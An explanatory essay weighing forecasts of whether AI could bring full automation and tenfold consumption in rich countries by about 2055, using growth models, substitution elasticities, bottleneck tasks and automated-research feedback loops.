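# How soon AI could bring a fully automated, high-consumption economy, and how sure one can be

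## What exactly is being forecast?

A fully automated economy is one in which machines do nearly all the work in production, including physical work. No such economy exists. Some economists and AI researchers think artificial intelligence could bring one about within a few decades and make people many times richer. Others expect growth to stay close to its historical pace. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) puts that pace at about 2% a year per person in the richest economies since 1900, with no sign of a speed-up.

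In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, on economic growth of 10 to 15% a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas on an economy that doubles repeatedly in the 2030s. Moll and Imas themselves consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

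Some of this is real disagreement about the world. Some of it comes from people answering different questions. A person who expects AI to "automate the economy" may have any of these claims in mind:

- AI can do nearly all cognitive work, the kind people do at a desk.
- Robots can do nearly all physical work, such as wiring a house or changing a hospital bed.
- Firms actually use the machines for that work.
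- Output grows much faster than it does now.
- Most people consume far more than they do now.

Each of these can hold without the next. To see how, one needs a few terms from economics.

### The vocabulary

Gross domestic product (GDP) is roughly the value of everything a country produces in a year, such as bread, phones, haircuts and doctors' appointments. "Real" GDP is adjusted for inflation. Gross world product is the same measure for the whole world. Davidson (2021) points out in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that it also equals the number of people times their average income, because whatever one person spends becomes someone else's income.

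Capital is everything productive besides labour. In a barber shop, it is the chair and the scissors (an example from Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, 2025). Suppose the shop has $100 left after paying for shampoo and electricity, and $60 goes to the barbers and $40 to the owner. The labour share is then 60%. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same figure for the whole US economy.

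If the same barbers with the same chairs find a better way to book customers and give 10% more haircuts, their total factor productivity (TFP) has risen by 10%. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a standard formula for output, Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, where A is TFP, L is labour and K is capital. Doubling labour and capital together doubles output. Doubling labour alone raises it by only 62%, because the extra barbers have to share the chairs.

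A task is a single type of work, such as reviewing contracts. Korinek and colleagues distinguish the task from its instances, the individual contract reviews, so that AI can spread gradually within a task, with machines reviewing some contracts and lawyers reviewing others.

The last term, the elasticity of substitution, matters most. It measures how far people switch between two things when their relative price changes. If margarine gets 1% cheaper relative to butter, and shoppers raise the ratio of margarine to butter they buy by 3%, the elasticity is 3. For left and right shoes it is zero, because nobody buys extra left shoes when they are on sale. Two things are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits total output. Korinek and colleagues assume 0.5 for the tasks that make up the economy, while noting that published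 estimates fall on both sides of 1.

### How the claims come apart

AI could master desk work while robots lag. Korinek and colleagues assume this in their scenarios for 2026 to 2030, where AI directly affects only cognitive occupations, and not jobs such as electrician or builder. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and pay outside the cognitive occupations ends up 34% higher than it would have been without AI.

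Whether replacing *all* cognitive labour would make output take off depends heavily on the elasticity. If AI makes a share s of the economy's inputs free and unlimited while everything else stays the same, and the elasticity σ is below 1, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). When s is one half, output rises sixteenfold at an elasticity of 0.8 and doubles at 0.5. At 0.2 it gets a one-time rise of 19%, which ordinary growth of 2% a year delivers in nine years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the same 19% from an illustrative calculation in which AI takes over all cognitive labour and thereby half of the economy's inputs.

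AI's ability to do work also doesn't mean that people will use it for that work. By Davidson's dating, electric power spread through the factories and homes of Britain and the United States between 1880 and 1950, taking seventy years to go from early installations to ordinary use. Forecasters struggle to separate ability from use even when told to. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 1,714 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked 774 when that would be true of every *occupation*. Both groups read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

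Since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, a gap of 69 years makes little sense. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused it. They suggest, among other things, that "occupations" made people think of physical work, or that respondents considered adoption despite the instruction not to. The question format mattered too. Researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put even odds on the tasks milestone 17 years out, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years out. AI has advanced so much since 2023 that the dates now deserve little weight, but the warning about wording still applies.

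A forecast of automation is also a poor substitute for a forecast of growth, and vice versa, because the link between the two seems to depend heavily on each modeller's assumptions. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises simulations by Korinek and Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year, while wages fall by about 85%. In GATE, a simulation model that the research group Epoch AI describes in *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

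People could become very rich while human work remains. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes an economy where machines build more machines without human help, but consumer goods still require human labour. Consumption grows exponentially while labour's share of income stays constant. The paper treats this as an edge case because it requires an elasticity of substitution between machines and labour of exactly 1 in making consumer goods. A more robust possibility is that customers will still want people to provide childcare, sport or religious services, whatever machines can do.

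Everything could also be automated while many people stay poor. About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative net worth, according to Trammell and Patel, and 42% held no stocks in 2022. In a hypothetical case where output rises tenfold while the labour share drops from 60% to 5%, total wages fall from 0.6 to 0.5 of the original output. A household that lives on wages alone is then a sixth poorer, even though the economy is ten times as rich. Heavy reinvestment would also make living standards rise more slowly than output. If the share of output that goes into new machines rises from 20% to 60%, a tenfold rise in output raises consumption only fivefold.

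### Growth rates and levels

"Explosive growth" means growth in world output of 30% a year or more. Davidson set that threshold in 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He multiplied by ten the roughly 3% a year at which the world economy has grown since 1900. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had already used "20–30%" to define transformative AI in a draft. The threshold is a convenient round multiple and has no special significance in growth theory.

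Erdil and Besiroglu tightened the definition by requiring output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Otherwise, recovery from a catastrophe could count, since an economy that loses a quarter of its output and regains it within a year has grown by 33%.

People who bet money on explosive growth have to define it this carefully. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* quotes a wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders that applies the 130% rule to world output up to 2043, or alternatively a similar test to energy use. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), to which Moll is a party, depends on whether US output *per person* rises at least 15% above its prior peak in a single year by the end of 2033. Both are called bets on explosive growth, but a 16% jump in US output per person in 2032 would settle the second without settling the first.

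Growth compounds, so its long-run effect is hard to judge by intuition. At an annual growth rate of g, output after T years is (1 + g)^T times its starting level. The table applies this formula to five rates.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 8.0% | 9 years | 3.2 times | 10 times |
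| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,620 times |

This is why Moll and Imas advise first deciding how many times richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the yearly growth rate. Growth of 15% a year feels like a moderate forecast, but over 15 years it would make people eight times as rich. Doubling their wealth in that time, which feels like a bold forecast, would take 4.7% a year. They add that growth will not jump overnight, so it would have to be faster in later years to reach a given level. If it stays at 2% a year for the first 15 years, it would have to be 14.3% a year for the next 15 to make people ten times as rich by year 30.

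The advice helps people see what they have committed themselves to, but it is weaker as evidence about what will happen, since a level can seem absurd merely because nobody has lived through it. Davidson reports estimates that world output once took thousands of years to double, and an observer from that time would have found the last two centuries absurd too. Moll and Imas name five assumptions, from economy-wide automation to automated research, that would all have to hold for double-digit growth, so their case does not rest on the arithmetic.

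Some economies have grown by 8% a year or more. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection* lists spells of double-digit growth in China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea. But these were poor economies catching up by adopting machines and methods that already existed elsewhere, which countries at the technological frontier can't do. The economist Diane Coyle writes in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that US growth reached roughly 5% a year in the late 1990s, and credits broadband with about one point of that. A tenfold rise in 30 years would require 8% growth every year, three points more than the US reached in that boom.

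### What GDP leaves out

All these rates refer to measured output, which is an imperfect guide to how well people live. GDP counts a restaurant meal but leaves out most of the value of one cooked at home, and it barely registers free software. Statisticians try to adjust for improvements in quality, such as a better phone, with mixed success, and wholly new products are harder still to account for. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the US consumer surplus from generative AI, meaning what users would have paid for it beyond what they did pay, at $172 billion a year by early 2026. GDP misses nearly all of that, but the sum is only about half a per cent of US output, so for now the omission makes little difference.

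Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, raises a deeper problem that better surveys cannot fix. Real growth is an average of how fast the quantity of each good grows, weighted by its share of spending. If an economy produces only food, and 5% more of it each year, it grows by 5% a year. Suppose somebody then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. As people get their fill of food, they spend a larger share of their money on music, and measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%, even though everybody has as much food as before and now has music too.

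If AI introduces many new kinds of goods, the same thing could happen on a much larger scale. Trammell thinks very fast measured growth is the natural thing to expect once machines do everything, but that measured growth could also fall below today's rate while life improved enormously. His argument applies to real consumption as much as to GDP, so forecasting consumption instead doesn't avoid the problem.

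### The event to forecast

The question is how likely it is that, by about 2055, today's rich countries will reach full automation *and* the typical person in them will consume ten times as much as today.

"Typical" means the median person, because large gains for a few owners can raise the average tenfold. "Nearly all work" leaves room for jobs in which customers are paying specifically for a human. Machines that could do the work but are not used do not count. Consumption is measured by official figures for real consumption, though Trammell objects that people could live far better than those figures show. If so, a narrow miss in the official figures would mean little.

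Steady growth of 8% a year would raise consumption tenfold by the forecast date, provided the typical person's consumption keeps pace with output. The event therefore doesn't require explosive growth. Nine years of growth at 30% would also be enough, so an economy that still looks ordinary in the mid-2040s could reach tenfold consumption in time. The probability that automation and tenfold consumption both happen cannot exceed the probability of the less likely one. How far below it falls depends on how much automation raises the chance of tenfold consumption.

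## Why would replacing labour with machines speed up growth?

Most arguments for much faster growth start from the idea that if machines could do people's work, a country could expand its workforce by ordering more machines. A country that wants twice as many bakers now has to wait a generation for them. If machines could do the bakers' work, it could order them the way a bakery orders a second oven.

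Under the formula in which output depends on labour to the power 0.7 and capital to the power 0.3, if the owner of the barber shop doubles the chairs and scissors but keeps the same barbers, the shop gives 23% more haircuts. Doubling the equipment again adds another 23%, but costs twice as much as the first doubling. Equipment also wears out, so more and more of what the owner reinvests goes on replacing broken chairs. Eventually all of it does, and the shop stops growing. Economists call this the Solow model, in which income per person can keep rising only if technology keeps improving.

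Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons to think growth could become explosive once machines can do what people do. The stock of artificial workers could grow very quickly. Automated research could make technology improve faster and faster. A quick wave of automation could also multiply output within a few years, even if growth then returned to normal.

### Machines that make machines

If K is the value of all capital, Y is a year's output, s is the share of output that people save and invest, and d is the share of capital that wears out in a year, then capital grows by sY − dK that year. Dividing by K gives its growth rate, s × (Y/K) − d.

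When the shop buys more chairs for the same barbers, Y/K falls, and this is what drags growth down to zero. If the owner can buy robot barbers along with the chairs, twice the capital gives twice the haircuts. Y/K stays where it is, and output grows as fast as capital:

growth = saving rate × (output / capital) − depreciation

Suppose machines do all the work, people save 25% of output, capital is worth three years' output, and 5% of it wears out each year. Growth is then 25% × 1/3 − 5%, or about 3% a year, which is no faster than the world economy grows now. If people save 40% instead, and capital is worth only one year's output, growth is 40% − 5%, or 35% a year. The table gives other combinations, all with 5% depreciation.

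| Capital is worth | Saving 25% | Saving 40% | Saving 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years' output | 3.3% | 8.3% | 15% |
| 1 year's output | 20% | 35% | 55% |
| 6 months' output | 45% | 75% | 115% |

So full automation does not guarantee explosive growth. The machines must also be cheap compared with what they produce, which includes more machines. But consumption can rise tenfold without explosive growth. Even if capital is worth three years' output, a saving rate of 40% gives growth of 8.3% a year, which would raise consumption tenfold in about 32 years. That includes the time needed to recover from an initial cut in consumption from 75% to 60% of output.

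Fast depreciation can slow growth considerably. Chips wear out or go out of date much faster than buildings, and Erdil and Besiroglu spread the cost of an AI chip over only three years. If 30% of all capital wore out each year instead of 5%, growth in the 35% case would drop to 10%.

Firms would want machine workers long before the machines were cheap enough to cause explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu count 165 million American workers and $70 trillion of American capital, and Trammell and Korinek put US output in 2024 at $29 trillion. If labour earns 70% of that, a worker contributes about $123,000 a year and a dollar of capital about 12 cents. At any price below about $1 million, a machine would then be a better investment than ordinary equipment if it did everything a worker does, cost nothing to run and lasted as long as other capital. But if machines keep earning only 12 cents on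 the dollar, a society that saves 25% of its income reinvests 3 of those cents, while 5 cents' worth of machine wears out. That is too little to replace the machines, so growth still depends on better technology.

Trammell and Korinek add that firms could start using robots even if robots never get cheaper. As technology improves, wages rise, so a machine that can do all work at some fixed cost will eventually become cheaper than human workers. They conclude that rapid growth with a falling labour share will probably come at some point. That may well be right, but it could happen in 2040 or in 2200.

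Better technology also speeds up growth after full automation, because each machine produces more, including more machines. If output per unit of capital improves by 2% a year in the 3% case, growth starts at about 5% and reaches 12% after thirty years.

Land cannot multiply like this, and natural resources earn a little under 5% of income today. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if land's share stays at 5%, each percentage point of TFP growth produces 20 points of output growth in the long run, compared with 1.5 when capital earns a third of income. But starting from the 3% case, with TFP rising 1% a year, output growth would take about eighty years to reach 10%. For a forecast about 2055, the initial cost of the machines therefore matters far more than the long-run growth rate.

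### How cheaply could machines copy themselves?

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap an artificial worker has to be for growth to pass 30% a year without technological progress. The worker must cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save. That limit is about $15,000 if they save 20% and $40,000 if they save 40%.

Erdil and Besiroglu start from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain does about 10^15 calculations a second. Hardware of that speed cost about $15,000 when they wrote in 2023, right at the limit for a saving rate of 20%. The result is fragile because at the high end of Carlsmith's range, the brain does ten times as many calculations, the artificial worker costs $150,000, and a society would have to save its entire output to reach 30% growth. The calculation also assumes software as efficient as a brain, leaves out the robot's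 body, and ignores the effect of a rush to buy chips on their price. But Erdil and Besiroglu expect hardware prices to halve about every two and a half years, which would make chips sixteen times cheaper in a decade. They don't strongly endorse the calculation.

A subtler objection concerns consumption. Twice as many people can produce twice as much by doing everything twice, without anyone getting richer. But if a billion artificial workers join the economy and only humans consume, each human has to find a use for far more goods and services. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the rich already do. In most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the wealthiest residents would multiply output many times without any new inventions. This seems right for a tenfold rise but is less obvious for a thousandfold one.

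Much of what people buy also takes physical work, so robots and factories have to multiply along with the chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes an "industrial explosion", in which automated mines, factories and power plants build more of themselves. Suppose an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of factories are making copies while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years, or about 32% a year.

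Two years is a realistic time to build one factory. MacAskill and Moorhouse give one to three years for high-tech factories and power plants, and Tesla built its Shanghai plant in ten months. But Tesla could buy machine tools, chips and steel from existing firms. For the whole economy to double in two years, the entire supply chain has to double in that time, including the chip plants and copper mines.

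They also work out how quickly a robot could pay for itself. A good humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and could work almost around the clock, or five times the hours of an employee who earns $50,000 a year. Its work would therefore be worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 a year for power, computing and repairs, the robot would pay for itself in under six months.

This is a good argument that the first capable robots would sell, but a weaker guide to growth, because it values the robot's work at a human wage. If robots became so common that their work was worth a tenth as much, the same robot would bring in $25,000 a year and earn nothing after its running costs. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the rush would last only until the market saturates, but they also expect robots to get cheaper. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total ever installed.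 If robot prices fell at the same rate, a 100,000-fold rise in the total ever made would cut the price of a robot by 97.5%, to about $2,500. How fast robots multiply would therefore depend on whether their cost falls faster than the value of their work.

MacAskill and Moorhouse look to biology for an upper limit on how fast an economy could grow. A population of fruit flies can double its total weight in less than a week, which shows that complicated things with brains, digestion and moving parts can copy themselves quickly. But flies start from ready-made food, whereas an industrial economy has to start from ore, so flies are a poor guide to growth in 2055.

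Energy and mineral supplies are probably large enough to support this growth. People use about 0.01% as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times today's use. With current panels this would take about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the amount in all known and suspected deposits, so it would require extracting copper from poorer rock or designing panels that need less of it. A tenfold rise in consumption would strain supplies much less than a hundredfold rise in energy use.

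### Why hasn't past automation done this already?

Machines have been taking over human work for two centuries, and growth in the richest countries has stayed at about 2% a year for more than half of that time. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones offered an explanation in 2019, which Trammell and Korinek present in simplified form. In their model, production requires many tasks that complement one another, and each year machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks people still do. The displaced workers move into the remaining human tasks, so each time the number of those tasks halves, each one gets twice as many workers.

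With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and plenty of capital, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces growth of 2% a year, whether people still do most tasks or only a few. On this account, automation has been driving growth all along, and automating the remaining tasks much faster, or running out of them, would be new.

Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar model for their argument about a quick wave of automation. Suppose machines make 90% of tasks almost free and everybody moves into the other 10%, which then have ten times as many workers. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. If the displaced workers stayed at home, it would rise only tenfold. Growth would average more than 30% a year if the hundredfold rise took less than about seventeen years, and 16.6% if it took thirty.

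The hundredfold figure depends on several assumptions. Workers have to be able to move into the tasks that remain, so that an accountant can become an electrician or a nurse. Machines have to supply practically unlimited amounts of the automated tasks, because if they raise the input to each task only tenfold, output cannot rise more than tenfold. And if people still have to do 25% of tasks instead of 10%, output rises only sixteenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that their model gives no reason to prefer one share to another, and they consider this argument less robust than their other two. Consumption could still rise tenfold if one of these assumptions failed, but hardly if all of them did.

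### What if machines also do the research?

So far this section has considered only machines that produce things. Machines could also look for better ways to produce them. Whether that would make growth accelerate depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

A common way to model this is

growth of technology = c × R^λ / A^β

where R is research effort, A is the level of technology and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time, and β measures how much harder each further improvement gets. MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Doubling the number of researchers then speeds up progress by only 68%, partly because some of them duplicate each other's work. Once technology is twice as good, the same researchers make progress less than a fifth as fast, because they have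 already used up the easier ideas.

In this model, research effort has to keep growing for technology to improve at a steady rate. With these numbers, it has to grow by 4% a year for technology to improve by 1.25% a year. Bloom and colleagues estimated that the world's effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced no faster. Economists call growth semi-endogenous when it comes from research but can last only as long as something else, usually population growth, keeps adding researchers.

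Machines could be that something else. Suppose they do the research while production still needs people as it does now, with output proportional to capital to the power 0.3 for a given workforce and technology. A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1.43%, because people reinvest part of the gain in more capital. If research keeps its share of capital, the number of machine researchers also rises by 1.43%. They eventually improve technology by 1.43% × λ/β, or another 0.45%. The next round improves technology by 0.2%, and each later round adds less.

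If machines also do all the work in production, and only land, which earns 5% of income, is in fixed supply, a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 20%. The extra research then improves technology by a further 6%, so each round is bigger than the last and growth accelerates.

In general, progress accelerates if

(λ/β) / (1 − α) > 1

where α is the exponent on capital in production. Trammell and Korinek explain this condition and credit Aghion, Jones and Jones with showing that the loop can be strong enough even while people still do part of the work. Erdil and Besiroglu rest their argument about research on the same condition. With their figure of 0.32 for λ/β, α has to exceed 0.68. It is around 0.3 today and would be close to 1 under full automation. They consider this moderately strong evidence, since the same theory accounts fairly well for the long acceleration of growth before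 the twentieth century and for its end. All of that history comes from human researchers, though, so it is only indirect evidence about machines.

These returns are averages for the whole economy, and returns to computing research have been much higher. Chip efficiency has doubled about every 18 months while the number of chip researchers grew only a fifth as fast. Trammell and Korinek therefore put λ/β for chips at about 5, assuming the industry gained nothing from research elsewhere. For AI software they report a figure above 1. AI could also add many researchers. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling every ten months.

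A loop within computing could thus accelerate even where the economy-wide loop fades out. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model both loops together in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. In their model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, the same economists report that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth.

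A threshold of 13 per cent looks suspiciously low, because tractors, looms and computers have taken over far more than that share of the work people did in 1900, and growth did not explode. The threshold is low because the model assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between tasks, which rules out bottleneck tasks, as the column acknowledges. If such tasks exist, explosive growth requires AI to keep taking over new ones fast enough. Even without them, output in an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to become infinite. The thresholds therefore deserve little weight. A more useful result is that automating chip research matters much more in the model than automating the production of ordinary goods.

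### Why a software loop might stall

The quickest loop needs no new factories, because better algorithms let the same chips run more artificial researchers, who find better algorithms. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, a rough research note, gives this loop about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating AI progress by itself. It gives about 65% for a loop that improves chip technology and 80% for one that produces more chips.

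AI researchers learn a lot from experiments, which also need chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats research as a combination of thinking and computing power, so the result depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. If each makes up half of the input to research, and thinking becomes unlimited while the number of chips stays fixed, research effort can at most double at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise sixteenfold at 0.8. These are the same limits as for unlimited cognitive labour in the whole economy. At an elasticity of 1 or more there is no ceiling, because more thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments.

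Other sciences have slower experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century's worth of technological progress in ten years would take about 600 times today's research effort. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches that of humans, enough for more than 300 years of progress. But some experiments have to follow one another, and more research effort doesn't make a drug trial in humans run faster. When MacAskill and Moorhouse let progress rise only with the logarithm of research effort, the ten-million-fold increase makes it about thirteen times faster, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They still think a century in a decade is more likely than not, because AI could simulate some experiments and design the others much better. Research has never been done on anything like this scale, so past data can't settle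 which formula is right.

Trammell and Korinek raise two further problems. Some knowledge comes only from making and using things, so it may accumulate no faster than the economy grows. Investors may also lose interest if each invention becomes obsolete almost immediately. In one model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, automating part of the research process slows growth for this reason.

Each trip around the loop also takes time, which the philosopher Ord (2026) calls the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In the usual equations, improvements feed back instantly, and AI capability can become infinite on a particular date. Ord shows that if every round takes at least a week, only a limited number of rounds fit in before any date, so capability stays finite however large each step is. Capability could become infinite only if the rounds kept getting shorter without limit.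 For example, if the first doubling of computer speed took two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink like that, since training a model takes months and a new way of making chips can take decades. He considers it plausible that AI capability would grow faster and faster as machines replaced human researchers, then grow at a fast but steady rate once generation times could get no shorter, and then level off. It might level off early, because much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, and AI may stop improving at work that can't be checked this way.

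The infinite output in the six-year simulation is therefore best read as very fast growth followed by something the equations leave out. For tenfold consumption, how far the loop runs before it stalls matters more. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. That would be a shock to the AI industry, but it would not itself produce physical goods such as houses. Trammell and Korinek suspect that automating research alone would speed up growth only for a while, unless the research produces machines that can also take over production. In that case, growth would again depend on how cheaply those machines can make more of themselves.

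## What could keep growth slow even if AI becomes very capable?

Many economists expect growth to stay modest for decades because of bottleneck tasks, which are slow or costly tasks that limit total output however cheap the others become. For example, if a bakery gets a machine that makes unlimited free dough but still has only one driver, it can sell no more bread than the driver can deliver. Firms may also be slow to reorganise around AI, and shortages of land or power, or opposition from voters, could slow growth too.

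### How much do bottleneck tasks hold back output?

Suppose people do every task in an economy. Machines then take over a share b of the tasks and do them for free, in unlimited amounts, while the displaced workers move to the tasks that remain. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, output per worker rises at most by a factor of

(1 − b)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If σ is 0.5 and machines take over half the tasks, the factor is 4. The table gives other cases, including the hundredfold rise from automating 90% of tasks. Its last row gives the share of tasks that machines must take over before output can rise tenfold.

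| Share of tasks machines take over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 times | 2 times | 2.4 times |
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 5.7 times |
| 90% | 27 times | 100 times | 316 times |
| Share needed for 10 times | 80% | 68% | 60% |

Bottleneck tasks don't rule out a tenfold rise in consumption. Even if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.3, consumption could rise that much while people still did a fifth of today's tasks. But partial automation can raise output surprisingly little. At the same elasticity, output would less than triple if machines did half of all tasks for free.

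The formula gives a level of output, and growth depends on how long the economy takes to reach it. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 30% of tasks doubles output. Growth averages about 20% a year if the doubling takes four years, but less than 2% if it takes forty, a rate people might not notice as unusual.

### What does past automation suggest about the pace?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate the pace from American history. They treat AI as the latest step in a long process of automation, as Aghion, Jones and Jones did in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, either a person or a machine can do any task, and a firm switches to the machine as soon as it is cheaper. At the moment of the switch the two cost the same, so the firm gains nothing. It gains later, because the machine keeps getting better while the person hardly does.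 TFP growth then has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline was at most −0.1% a year, capital earned 35% of income, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. That gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year, which matches actual TFP growth. If firms had kept using machines only for the tasks they already did in 1950, at least 87% of that growth would not have happened, however good those machines became.

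These numbers depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgement about which tasks machines were doing in each decade. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the essential tasks in each industry and say when machines took them over. According to its answers, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the minimum lead of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

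Their elasticity of 0.3 has better support. It comes from a survey of estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, and in their model that elasticity is an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. They also point out that the share of business income spent on computers has fallen from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If cheap computing could easily replace other things, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it. But these computers could do only a limited range of tasks, and firms might well spend a growing share on machines that could do many more.

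Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future in two ways. In the first, machines keep improving at the pace of the whole private economy, and growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075. By 2060, income per person is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. In the January version of the paper, which used an elasticity of 0.5, the gain was 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. Jones and Tonetti describe the numbers as preliminary in both versions, and in January they called the ChatGPT estimates the paper's own "weak link", their term for a bottleneck.

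If the whole economy instead behaves as the computer industry has, machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. By 2050, income per person is 7.4 times what constant growth would have given, or about thirteen times its 2020 level. The simulation's dates are probably too early, because it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, which the American economy has not sustained. If the economy started on this path in 2026, it would be about thirteen times as rich in 2056. Tenfold consumption by 2055 is therefore about right in this simulation, though far out of reach in the other.

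In the slow simulation, growth eventually climbs to 19% a year because automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation, but this takes far longer than a lifetime. The climb is slow because, as Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, machines have to take over the vast majority of bottleneck tasks before growth speeds up much. For example, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion in an instant.

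*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that the model contains nothing specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. This is a serious problem for the slow simulation. For most of the period since 1950, each machine did one kind of job, so engineers had to start afresh with each task, and the hardest tasks waited longest. AI that can learn most tasks from general training, along with robots that can do the same for physical work, could take over many of the remaining tasks at once. The elasticity between tasks would then matter much less, because few human tasks would be left to limit output. The steady growth since 1950 is also a short sample. In Asterisk, Besiroglu points out that growth sped up after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution.

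Even AI that can learn tasks in general might take a long time to automate the last of them. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that learn from data, and finds that the last stretch of automation is always slow. Even if machines eventually take over every task, the share that people do shrinks as a power law, so each halving takes much longer than the one before. Yet growth in the model can still become explosive once people reinvest in more machines. Slow progress on the last tasks would therefore delay full automation more surely than it would delay tenfold consumption.

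History helps explain how bottleneck tasks work, but it is a poor basis for predicting how quickly AI could remove them. The actual pace could exceed even that of the fast simulation, which only assumes that every industry moves as quickly as the fastest one did in the past.

### Why does GATE predict so much more growth?

*GATE* (2025) models how spending on AI chips and training affects the share of tasks AI can do, and how that share affects output. In the model, growth can pass 20% a year when 30% of tasks are automated, even though tasks are treated as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6.

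The elasticity explains part of the difference from Jones and Tonetti, but the speed of automation explains more. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, as in the American data, they need 21 years to take over 30%. In GATE, they do so within a few years. The table applies the bottleneck formula to both elasticities and both speeds, counting only growth from automation.

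| Elasticity between tasks | 30% of tasks in 21 years | 30% of tasks in 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.5% a year | 14% a year |
| 0.6 | 4.3% a year | 25% a year |

Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.6 nearly doubles growth, while cutting the time machines need to take over tasks from 21 years to four makes growth more than five times as fast. Which model is closer to the truth therefore depends mainly on how quickly machines will take over tasks, and economic theory offers little guidance on that.

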